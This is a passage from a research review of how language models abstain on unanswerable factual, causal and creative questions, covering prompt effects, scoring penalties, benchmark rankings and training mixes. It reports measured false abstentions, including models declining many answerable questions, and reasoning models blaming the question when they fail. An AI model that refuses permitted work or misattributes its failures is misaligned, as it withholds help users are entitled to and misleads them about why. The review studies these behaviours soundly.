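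Ling and colleagues argue that the models often work out the right answer and then override it at the end. For their first piece of evidence, they used a separate classifier to judge whether the reasoning that the models wrote before answering supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. Adding "Unknown" raised the share of cases in which the classifier did not find the right answer only from 34.4% to 37.0%, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy.

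But this evidence is weak for the problems that the models declined. The classifier found the right answer in 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite answer in 37.4%. According to the paper's appendix, this split is indistinguishable from an even one.

One of the paper's examples, which Ling and colleagues treat as sound reasoning followed by the wrong final answer, can also be explained by incomplete reasoning. The facts imply that Jack is human and state that Jack is either a human or a phone, so the claim that Jack is an iPhone is false. The model wrote only that nothing showed Jack to be an iPhone. That doesn't disprove the claim, so the model's answer of "Uncertain" followed from its reasoning.

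The researchers also examined the layers through which three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, process text. They used the logit lens, which shows which words a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Adding the option to answer "Unknown" made that answer more likely mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The increase was largest in the version trained on example instructions and replies, and almost absent in the version whose only training after the initial stage was reinforcement learning.

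This shows where the preference for "Unknown" appears. The researchers inferred from the late rise in "Unknown", and from the models' success when they had to choose, that the middle layers contained the correct answer. They did not test this. Some rise in "Unknown" was likely anyway, because only one of the two prompts contained the word.

The commercial models also ran on a partner company's servers, where, according to the paper, they performed very differently from the public versions. In a separate test of Google's Gemma 4 models, the larger instruction-trained models chose "Unknown" less often than the smaller ones, so the effect may be weaker in today's leading models.

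### What happens when the prompt tells a model to abstain?

An explicit instruction can move a model from never abstaining to always abstaining. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three models 100 questions with the space for supporting evidence left empty. None abstained on any question without an instruction to do so. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62.

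These models are old, and the test can't measure their ability to abstain. Every question called for abstention, so the test could not detect models abstaining when they should have answered. The grader also recognised an abstention only if the reply began with that word. The original prompt gave the models no reason to use it, and a reply such as "I don't know" would have counted as a hallucination.

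Hintsanen also ran a smaller test that included ten answerable questions. When given the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrongly declined to answer one of them. Ten questions are too few to reliably estimate how often the models wrongly decline, and Hintsanen did not try other wordings of the instruction.

### Do larger penalties make models more cautious?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. If a model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is positive only when c is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty is 1 point, about 91% when it is 10 and about 99% when it is 100.

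The models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that most of these models usually got wrong. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini needed at least 91% confidence to justify answering, but its stated confidence on that test averaged 67%. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence and the penalty.

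The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score, but each model would have scored higher still by abstaining on every question. The stated confidence contained useful information that the models did not use, but it was not accurate enough for such severe penalties.

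The prompt's wording may have contributed to the low abstention rates. It named "ABSTAIN" as an option but also told the model to provide its best answer. Adding an instruction to abstain when confidence was too low made almost no difference. The line in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" had a very large effect, though it was tested on different models and questions. So an evaluator can't measure a prompt effect on one test and subtract it from the results of another.

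A better prompt can improve which questions a model declines, as well as how many. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that states the payoffs, asks for the model's confidence, and gives guidance about truthfulness and humility. On factual questions, this prompt led models to decline more of the questions they were likely to get wrong while still answering those they would have got right.

Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to creative writing, where people may disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is. In a poem for a grandfather's birthday, an invented ship might spoil the gift for one family and amuse another. Without an agreed penalty for errors, an evaluator can't calculate how confident the model should be before naming the ship.

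### Which comparisons between tasks survive?

Raw abstention rates from separate benchmarks can't show whether abstention depends on the task when the benchmarks also differ in how they ask. Models often ignored the contradictions in He and colleagues' writing requests, but those requests did not mention the option of asking for clarification, whereas AA-Omniscience explicitly encourages models to decline. The difference therefore can't show that models abstain less readily in creative writing than on factual questions. The gap that Okumura found between academic questions and requests for advice can't show an effect of the task either, because it compares two ways of asking within causal reasoning.

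GPT-6 Astra often guesses on AA-Omniscience but abstains almost exactly when it should on CausalDS. This contrast is harder to dismiss as an effect of how the question is asked, since both tests let the model abstain. But CausalDS provides a label or an empty field for abstaining, while AA-Omniscience leaves the model to decline in its own words, and that difference could account for some of the gap. It doesn't explain how well Astra tells apart the questions it should and shouldn't answer within CausalDS, because a prompt that merely encouraged abstention would also have produced many false abstentions, and Astra made almost none.

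Comparing types of question within one test is safer. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, all the questions were trivia and the models never abstained, so an invitation to abstain can't explain why their confidence was less informative on science questions than on pop culture questions.

Comparisons between models need more care, even when every model gets the same prompt, because the wording can change which model abstains more. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, with no scoring rule, OLMo 3 abstained on 12% of the questions and OLMo 2 on 1%. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, OLMo 3 abstained on 58% and OLMo 2 on 81%. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) also found that models reacted differently to the same wording. When a user insisted on a claim that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41 percentage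 points, while Gemma's hardly changed. If one model abstained more on factual questions and another on causal ones, this would count as a model-by-task interaction only if the pattern held under several wordings.

Differences in discrimination are more likely than differences in abstention rates to persist when the prompt changes. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removing the cautionary language from the prompt changed how often models abstained. But under both prompts, in all eight comparisons, they abstained more often on questions they would get wrong than on those they would get right. Some discrimination therefore remained, though its size may have changed.

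Researchers can also test whether a gap depends on the prompt. *MuSeToM* (2026) did this for questions about whether new information changes a character's beliefs. Models wrongly predicted a change more often on hard items than on easy ones, and a gap of 19 points remained after the researchers made the wording neutral and added an "uncertain" option. No published study appears to have run the same test across factual, causal and creative tasks, so the prompts could still explain part of any difference in abstention between them.

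## Do models that abstain well on one task abstain well on others?

To find out whether abstention is a stable property of a model, we need to know whether the models that abstain best on one task also do best on the others. Comparing average scores between tasks isn't enough. If models still abstained correctly more often on factual questions than on causal ones after evaluators removed every difference in prompting, that would show that abstaining is harder on causal questions. It wouldn't show that models have a separate capacity for each, just as a class can find geometry harder than algebra even if the same pupils come top in both.

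### Why average scores can't settle the question

Here are two invented cases, in which two models get scores from 0 to 1 for how well they abstain:

| | Factual | Causal | Creative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Case 1, model B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Case 2, model A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Case 2, model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.47 |

In the first case, both models score 0.5 lower on creative tasks than on factual ones, but model A leads by 0.1 on every task. A single general ability to abstain, applied to three tasks of unequal difficulty, would explain all of these scores. In the second case, A leads by 0.3 on factual questions and trails by 0.3 on causal ones. A developer who tested only factual questions would choose A, the wrong model for causal work.

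Statisticians separate these patterns by treating each score as a sum:

score = mean + model effect + task effect + model-by-task interaction + error

The mean is the average of the scores. The model effect is how far a model's average is above or below that mean, and the task effect is the same difference for a task's average. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does on a particular task than expected from the mean and those two effects. Error is the random variation in scores between repeats of the same test.

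The mean is 0.483 in both cases. If we ignore error, A's factual score is the sum of the mean, the model effect, the task effect and the interaction. In the first case, this is 0.483 + 0.05 + 0.267 + 0 = 0.8. In the second, it is 0.483 + 0.017 + 0.167 + 0.133 = 0.8, and the interaction is much larger than the model effect. If a model's ability to abstain is stable across tasks, interactions should be small compared with model effects, but task effects could be any size.

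*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models as raters, similarly distinguishes influences that reorder the rated items from influences that raise or lower all the scores together. Only the first kind affects the ranking.

If one model's lead over another shrinks from one task to the next, that is weaker evidence of an interaction between model and task than if the lead reverses. When two models score 0.6 and 0.8 on a hard task and 0.97 and 0.99 on an easy one, the gap shrinks mainly because neither can score above 1.

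Error can also look like interaction. If each score in the second case came from 100 items, the difference between two models would typically vary by about 0.07 by chance. A's lead of 0.1 on creative tasks might then be chance, but the swing from +0.3 to −0.3 would be very unlikely to be. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a single run can't separate the most specific interaction from error, so it uses three runs.

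*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to AI agents. Differences between benchmarks accounted for about 26% of the variation in results, and the tendency of particular models to do better on particular benchmarks accounted for about 2%. The analysis covered task completion, so we can't infer from it how strong this tendency is for abstention.

### Does any model lead on every kind of unanswerable question?

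No published study seems to have ranked the same models on abstention in all three task families. The broadest comparison is *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or call for a personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog that includes the prescribed milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the question.

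The study tested 20 models but included only ten in the main comparison. The others were mostly reasoning versions or intermediate training stages of related models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people. If it misread some models' phrasing more often than others', its mistakes could have changed the rankings.

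Abstention recall, the main measure, ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. For example, o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises but did worse overall.

The lack of a consistently best model is weak evidence against a general ability to abstain, because two equally good models would each do better on about half the datasets by chance. The relationship between accuracy and abstention is more informative. On mathematics problems with missing information, models that answered more questions correctly also abstained better. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models abstained worse. If the same models were more accurate on both datasets, their abstention rankings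 must have differed. Part of that difference may come from the models' training dates, because those dates determined which questions counted as unanswerable.

Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall, so the bigger models were not generally better at abstaining.

Training for reasoning had a much larger effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention was 24% worse on average after the reasoning training. It fell even on just the mathematics and science datasets, the subjects that such training is meant to improve. A loss across tasks is a model effect, so it is compatible with a general ability to abstain.

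Another comparison does suggest that which version of a model abstains better can depend on the kind of question. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models, at successive stages of training. The early stages raised recall for most kinds of question but lowered it for questions with missing context.

Recall alone can't show whether some models were better at telling when to abstain or just abstained more readily. *AbstentionBench* reports that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, but precision also depends on the mix of questions. When the researchers added a system prompt that described when to abstain, recall rose without a large loss of precision.

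### What do current models do?

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight recent models on a narrower task, multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one that included the correct answer among the options and one that replaced it with a wrong answer.

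When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36–49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. When the correct answer was missing, abstention rose by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra. The models therefore differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how much their abstention increased when the correct answer was missing.

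Astra's 63% and 74.1% give a d′ of only about 0.3 on the Arctic test. If this is the GPT-6 Astra that almost perfectly separated identifiable from unidentifiable effects on CausalDS, it discriminated far better on that test. But the Arctic test is hard partly because a model can detect that the right answer is missing only if it can recognise that answer. The test may overstate false abstention, since declining is correct when a model lacks knowledge of the subject.

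Readiness to answer was more consistent. Sol almost never abstained on the Arctic questions, and it also had a much higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience. This comparison covers only two models and two tests of scientific or factual knowledge, so it is at most a hint that models' thresholds for answering carry over from one task to another.

### Do rankings carry over from knowledge to reasoning?

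*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) introduced Abstain-QA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions that includes both fact-centred and reasoning tasks. These questions could show whether the same models abstain well on both kinds of task, but the paper's main findings are about how difficult abstaining is and how prompting affects it. Even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4, had trouble abstaining. Models improved on average when given stricter instructions or asked to reason step by step, but that doesn't show whether their ranking changed.

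UA-Bench gives a more direct comparison. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. The knowledge questions normally require a search, but the models had no search tools. The reasoning questions were olympiad mathematics problems and simpler problems with information missing. For each question, a model had to answer, declare the question unclear or incomplete ("data uncertain"), or declare that the question was beyond its ability ("model uncertain").

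The researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the two declarations and averaged them. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 72.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.8. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 81.4 and Claude scored 84.4. The ranking reversed, as in the second invented case, but the gaps are small enough that this might be luck.

The rank correlation between the knowledge and reasoning scores of all 18 models, calculated from Ren and colleagues' published scores, is about 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A model that did well on one kind of question therefore usually did well on the other.

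The agreement was weaker among models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering. The rank correlation is about 0.92 for the ten models without this mode and 0.60 for the eight with it. These groups are small, but the results for five Qwen3 models show what may be happening:

| Model | Knowledge, standard | Knowledge, thinking | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
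| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.3 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 38.4 | 45.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.2 | 54.2 | 77.6 | 34.1 |

Thinking mode raised the knowledge score for four of the five models but lowered the reasoning score for all five. Its effect therefore depended on the kind of task (an interaction), whereas in *AbstentionBench* reasoning training seemed to make models worse at abstaining in general.

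Some of this may come from how UA-Bench labels abstentions. On reasoning questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits but 68.1 for recognising flawed questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason treat every problem as solvable, so when they fail to solve one, they label the question as flawed. A model that declines a hard problem but gives the wrong reason has still abstained, but it loses marks on UA-Bench.

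The correlation of 0.76 is not clear evidence of shared discrimination either. UA-Bench counts a "model uncertain" reply as correct when the model failed to solve an answerable question, apparently including questions it failed only because it declined to answer. If so, the score barely penalises needless abstention, and a model that abstains readily would do well on both kinds of task. The unanswerable questions also come from different datasets than the answerable ones. One of these datasets is SelfAware, where Wagner found that the wording alone often reveals which questions are unanswerable.

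Even if models have a general tendency to monitor themselves, the self-rating that best predicts failure may depend on the task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate themselves after attempting 38 kinds of task, including factual, causal and moral questions. On reasoning tasks, ratings of how much effort the task had taken usually best predicted failure. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, ratings of confidence or ability were more often the best predictors.

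Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks. The statistical analysis allowed for some language models being more predictable than others overall, but it did not test whether their ranking changed between tasks or establish how much the effect of task differed between models.

The researchers then let six models abstain on the harder tasks. Asking Claude 4.5 Sonnet to consider the effort required before answering raised its F1 score for abstention from 0.32 to 0.59. The same request raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score only from 0.04 to 0.07, although it did make the model's advance ratings more informative. A model may therefore have a useful signal but rarely use it to abstain, just as models could recognise contradictory writing requests but didn't mention the contradictions.

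### How much disagreement between rankings is noise?

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on questions with accompanying documents. They call withholding an answer "refusal", but the reasons they test, such as missing or contradictory information, are grounds for abstention. They started with questions that leading models could already answer and added one of six kinds of flaw. This reduces the chance that a strong model scores well only because it knows more.

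When given several documents, even the best models correctly identified the reason to abstain in fewer than half of cases. Some models also declined to answer more than 60% of the questions they should have answered. But the lower scores with several documents reflect a difference between the tasks, and the tests also contained different mixes of flaws, with false premises making up about 35% of the multi-document test and 17% of the single-document one. Comparing the averages therefore can't isolate the effect of having more documents or show whether the models ranked differently on the two tests.

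Muhamed and colleagues also found that detecting a flaw and naming its type were separable skills. A model could rank well at detecting flaws and badly at naming their type, so two benchmarks might rank models differently only because one of them requires models to give a reason for abstaining.

AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, provides a better test of rank order because it reports separate scores for 17 models in eight categories. These are the percentages of task pairs that three of the strongest models got fully right:

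| Reason to hold back | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail in the request | 69.4 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Ambiguous request | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Conflicting instructions | 63.5 | 68.6 | 40.6 |
| High stakes | 53.3 | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| No suitable tool | 96.7 | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| Tool fails during the task | 49.2 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Conflicting evidence | 36.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
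| Risk emerges during the task | 74.2 | 66.7 | 60.7 |

Gemini leads all 17 models in four categories, Opus in two and GPT-5.5 in one. GLM-5, which is not in the table, leads on ambiguous requests. The average rank correlation between pairs of categories, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.35. A model's rank therefore seems to depend heavily on the category, especially compared with UA-Bench, where the correlation between the two halves is 0.76.

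However, each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once. A score near 50% would typically vary by about 9 points by chance. In the missing details and conflicting evidence categories, the 17 models' scores vary no more than we would expect from chance alone. If half of the variation between models in every category were noise, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.35.

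Some reversals are probably real. Gemini scores 21 points higher than GPT-5.5 when no suitable tool exists but 27 points lower when a tool fails during the task. Chance would rarely produce such a large swing between two models chosen in advance, but this pair is the most striking of many possible comparisons, which makes chance a more likely explanation. A model can apparently be good at abstaining when it lacks a tool from the start and much worse at abstaining when a tool fails partway through.

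The scores also combine abstaining with completing tasks. Opus and Gemini have almost the same overall score (59.4% and 59.5%), but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have carried out (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus), while Opus abstained properly on more of the others (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). Across all the models, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. The models ran in different agent software, usually their own developer's, which could account for some of the differences between them.

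*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* also has a problem with small numbers. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for correct ones. Eight of the 20 models behaved consistently across all six kinds of test.

Of these eight models, five almost never withdrew an answer, and one, DeepSeek R1, almost always did. Only two were consistently selective. Most of the stability therefore came from extreme thresholds for withdrawing answers, rather than a consistent ability to recognise mistakes.

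Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed the least stable, with a difference in withdrawal rates of 8 percentage points on one test and 93 on another. But its accuracy on the second test implies that it got only two of the 88 questions wrong, so a different decision on either of them would have changed the result by about 50 points. Moving the boundaries between the categories of behaviour by 5 points would also reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

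Both AgentAbstain and the battery therefore probably understate how consistent models are. Dong and colleagues also found that model rankings by discrimination mostly carried over to other benchmarks, which would fit a partly shared ability.

### Could existing results reveal a general factor?

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying traits that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. It would show a general capacity for abstention as one factor that affects a model's scores on every task, and separate capacities as several factors.

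Stanford's AIMS Lab has published a table of *AbstentionBench* results that researchers could use for a first attempt at this question. It covers 23 models and 31 measures of abstention, and 88% of the cells contain a score. The models' average scores range from 0.49 to 0.81. Researchers could calculate how similarly any two datasets rank the models, how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the datasets, and whether one factor explains most of the correlations. The lab's page doesn't include such an analysis, and there doesn't seem to be a published one elsewhere.

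The results would be rough, because with 23 models, a true correlation of 0.5 between two columns could easily appear as anything from 0.1 to 0.75. F1 is calculated from recall and precision, so a factor analysis that treated all three measures as independent tests could find a "general factor" that came from that calculation. A researcher would do better to use one measure per dataset and to avoid counting several versions of the same model as independent.

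The table also lacks the individual replies, so readers can't use it to estimate how much of each score is noise or to calculate a threshold for each model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* has more detailed results for IKP, a test of factual recall that records correct answers, wrong answers and refusals for 170 models. Comparable data for the same models on a causal or creative test would allow a much better factor analysis.

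Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests ranked the models almost identically. Scores on another benchmark, which rewards answering harmless requests, were negatively correlated with scores on those two.

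Those benchmarks concern safety refusals, so the three factors may not describe abstention. But abstention tests could produce a similar negative correlation. If one test contained only unanswerable questions and another only answerable ones, a model with a low threshold for abstaining would do well on the first and badly on the second. The scores could then look like evidence of two opposing abilities, even if the models differed only in their threshold.

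The survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues (a different team from AgentAbstain's), considers whether such abilities are general or specific. It separates three questions: whether a single mechanism underlies a model's self-monitoring, whether the quality of that monitoring is consistent across domains, and whether the answer depends on the particular skill. The survey found no research on the first or third. On the second, it reports that early evidence suggests differences between domains.

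For the second question, the survey relies on a study by Cacioli whose models and subjects match those in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* The corrected results of that trivia study still show large differences between subjects, although the ranking of models was partly stable. The study measured confidence rather than abstention, and only on trivia subjects. It is early evidence that self-monitoring varies with subject matter, but it does not show whether a model that abstains well on trivia would also abstain well on a causal question or a request for a poem.

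## Does the amount of training signal explain the differences between tasks?

Models might abstain unevenly because they get more practice at it on some tasks than on others. The argument has three steps:

1. Training often shows models when to withhold an answer to a factual question. It does so less often for causal questions and almost never for creative writing.
2. The more of this signal a model gets for a kind of task, the better it abstains on that task.
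3. Models should therefore abstain best on factual questions, less well on causal ones and worst in creative writing.

This report uses "supervision density" as a working label for the amount of training signal. Researchers who study abstention don't appear to use the phrase, so there is no agreed way to measure it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the nearest formal definition. It analyses learners that receive a correctness label at every k-th step of a reasoning process. If k is 1, nearly every step has a label. If k is at least the number of steps, the learner receives a label only for the final result. This definition measures how often labels arrive, but the labels mark whether a step is valid, not whether the model should answer.

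### What could "density" mean?

In its simplest sense, the amount of training signal is the share of training examples in which the right response is to withhold an answer. Even the effect of this share is hard to isolate, because adding such examples to a fixed amount of training leaves fewer examples of answering. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) deals with this problem in small networks that plan routes through a graph. Some of the networks also learned to abort a route that had gone wrong. Half of their training examples contained only an abort label, so each update included half as many correct routes as it did for the ordinary networks.

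The researchers therefore trained one pair of networks for twice as long. When the networks could retry after aborting, the one trained to abort beat the ordinary one by 2 percentage points, both after equal numbers of updates and after equal exposure to correct routes. Without retries, learning to abort lowered the success rate of smaller networks, by more than 11 percentage points on graphs of size 500.

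Density could also mean how easily someone can check the answers, and answers to causal questions are hard to check. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of asking how big a tumour would have been if the patient had received a different drug. Nobody can observe that outcome, and experiments that would answer related questions are expensive. The paper's solution is to have a language model write programs that simulate causal systems. Because each program contains all the rules of its system, running it gives the correct answer to any causal question about that system. Training on these simulations improved a model's causal reasoning, even though the variables had meaningless names.

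But a large supply of causal answers doesn't provide examples of abstention. CauSim gives the model a complete description of the system, so the questions have answers. To teach abstention, a developer would have to hide part of the system, such as a confounder.

Labels for abstention can also be easier to produce than answers. In CausalDS, for instance, the procedure that labels effects as identifiable or not doesn't require their sizes. Labels for abstention can therefore be easy to produce even where causal answer keys are scarce.

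A third possible meaning is how much each label tells the model. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to cope with memory compression, which discards part of a text to save space. They wanted the model to answer if the evidence survived and abstain if it didn't. One of their questions asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. To answer it, the model needs the founder's name, which is only a few tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

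The researchers labelled each example by how much of the evidence survived:

survival = tokens kept from the evidence ÷ tokens in the evidence

The model was supposed to answer if at least 80% of each necessary piece of evidence remained, and to abstain if less than 30% of any one of those pieces remained. The researchers discarded the examples in between.

Suppose the compression keeps half of the text. If the evidence is a whole paragraph of 100 tokens, about 50 of them survive, whether or not they include the founder's name. Every example falls between the two limits, so none is left for training. If the evidence is just the name, it usually survives or disappears as a whole. The entropy of the labels, which is zero when they don't vary, was 0.000 with paragraphs and 0.95 with short answers.

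Training on about 2,600 examples with the short-answer labels was enough to reduce confident wrong answers from 232 to 7 on 366 test examples that called for abstention. The model was still at least as likely as before to answer correctly when the evidence remained.

The same distinction would matter in creative writing. If a trainer marks a whole wedding toast as unacceptable, the model learns little about why. Marking only the invented meeting in a Lisbon bookshop would teach it which detail it should have asked about.

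### Is there less signal for causal and creative tasks?

The evidence that the amount of training signal explains the differences between tasks is indirect. AI companies rarely publish their training data in enough detail for anyone to count the examples of abstention for each type of task, so the best guide is what researchers have built.

Researchers have several collections of unanswerable factual questions, such as SelfAware and SQuAD 2.0. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) lists six earlier methods that use rewards to teach models when to abstain. All six rely on tasks with an objective signal, such as a missing premise or a checkable answer. None covers judging whether evidence supports a causal claim when no formal answer exists. Creative writing lacks even measurements of abstention, so large training sets for it seem unlikely.

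However, the signal for factual questions may be weaker than these collections suggest, because they mostly contain questions that nobody could answer. Labels for gaps in a model's knowledge have to be made separately for each model, and they go out of date when the model learns more. A model could train on thousands of unanswerable questions and still get little practice at recognising when it can't answer a question that does have an answer, such as who won an obscure award.

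### What happens when researchers add unanswerable examples?

The best evidence that the share of abstention examples matters comes from *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its test gives a model four profiles, each with a photo, a voice recording and some text, and asks about one person, whom the model may have to recognise from a face or a voice. In 359 of the 750 questions, none of the profiles is of that person, so the model should abstain.

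The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, by rewarding good replies. They varied the mix of training questions from no unanswerable ones to about equal numbers of both kinds. These are the results at the two extremes, with the overall scores after training calculated from the other two columns:

| | Correct when the person is present | Abstains when the person is absent | Overall |
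|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.0% | 39.6% | 36.7% |
| Trained with no unanswerable questions | 43.0% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Trained with about equal numbers | 24.3% | 63.0% | 43% |

Training the model without unanswerable questions nearly eliminated its existing abstention. A developer who trains a model only on answerable causal problems may therefore make it worse at abstaining on causal questions.

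Oh and colleagues recommend 0.6 to 0.8 unanswerable questions for each answerable one. In that range, the model still gave about as many correct answers as it could before training, and it abstained fairly often. The overall score was highest with equal numbers of each, but the model then gave far fewer correct answers. Training in the recommended range is also not clearly better than no training. In the paper's main experiment, which used a ratio of 0.6, the overall score was 34.1%, slightly below the 36.7% the model scored before training.

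Other results from the same study show that the share of unanswerable questions doesn't determine how often a model abstains. The researchers kept the ratio at 0.6 and changed only the rewards. A correct answer always earned 1 point. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold) are calculated from the two abstention rates:

| Rewards | Abstains when the person is absent | Abstains when the person is present | d′ | c |
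|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.6% | 25.1% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 point for correct abstention, −1 for either error | 28.8% | 10.8% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 for correct abstention, −0.5 for false abstention, −1 for an unsupported answer | 8.4% | 4.3% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 for correct abstention, −0.5 for either error | 26.7% | 15.3% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the same share of unanswerable questions, abstention when the person was absent ranged from 8.4% to 28.8%. The rewards mainly changed the threshold for abstaining. Discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions was poor throughout, and it varied so little that chance may explain much of the variation.

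Rewards for other skills also affected abstention. Part of the training rewarded the model for picking out the matching profile. When the researchers removed this reward, abstention rose from 26.7% to 61.3% in cases where the person was absent, but also from about 15% to 39% in cases where the person was present.

The number of examples mattered even less when the researchers trained the same model to imitate written replies. About 37.5% of those examples called for abstention. After 1,000 examples, the model abstained on 39.6% of the unanswerable test questions, the same as before, and after 10,000 it abstained on 40.1%.

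The experiment that varied the share of unanswerable training questions from zero to half used only one small model and one kind of task. It is good evidence that the mix of training examples can change abstention on that task, but it can't show that different mixes cause the differences between tasks.

### Does an example's content matter more than its weight?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed individual training examples instead of the overall mix. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on abstention. They then took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking and tried three changes:

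- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- keeping the user's request but replacing the reply with an abstention, or with a reply that encourages answering

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes moving abstention in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the replies worked much better. When they were rewritten as abstentions, the models abstained on more unanswerable questions, and when they were rewritten as answers, the models abstained on fewer.

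This supports the claim that abstention depends on training signal, but not the claim that giving the same signal more weight produces more abstention. The share of abstention examples could still matter. Rewriting 2.5% of the replies as abstentions raises that share by up to 2.5 percentage points, whereas doubling an example's weight raises it only if the original reply was an abstention.

The share of rewritten replies can't be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues also rewrote the same number of randomly chosen examples, and this had a smaller effect on abstention. The main measure was recall, so training may only have changed the models' thresholds for abstaining.

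*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes models trained to give vaguer answers when they are less confident. One comparison also held the number of examples fixed, using two training sets with the same 2,045 questions and one target reply for each. One set used replies based on a consensus, and the other used a single reply from the model, rewritten to match its own content and level of detail. Training on the consensus replies improved accuracy and usefulness in both subject areas. Training on the rewritten replies made the model worse on all four measures than it had been before training.

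### Can one example be enough?

Abstention does not seem to require a large number of training examples. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained reasoning models on a single arithmetic problem and got large improvements. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before it.

The method works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 replies to the problem without any special instruction.
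2. A frozen copy of the model receives the same problem with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain.
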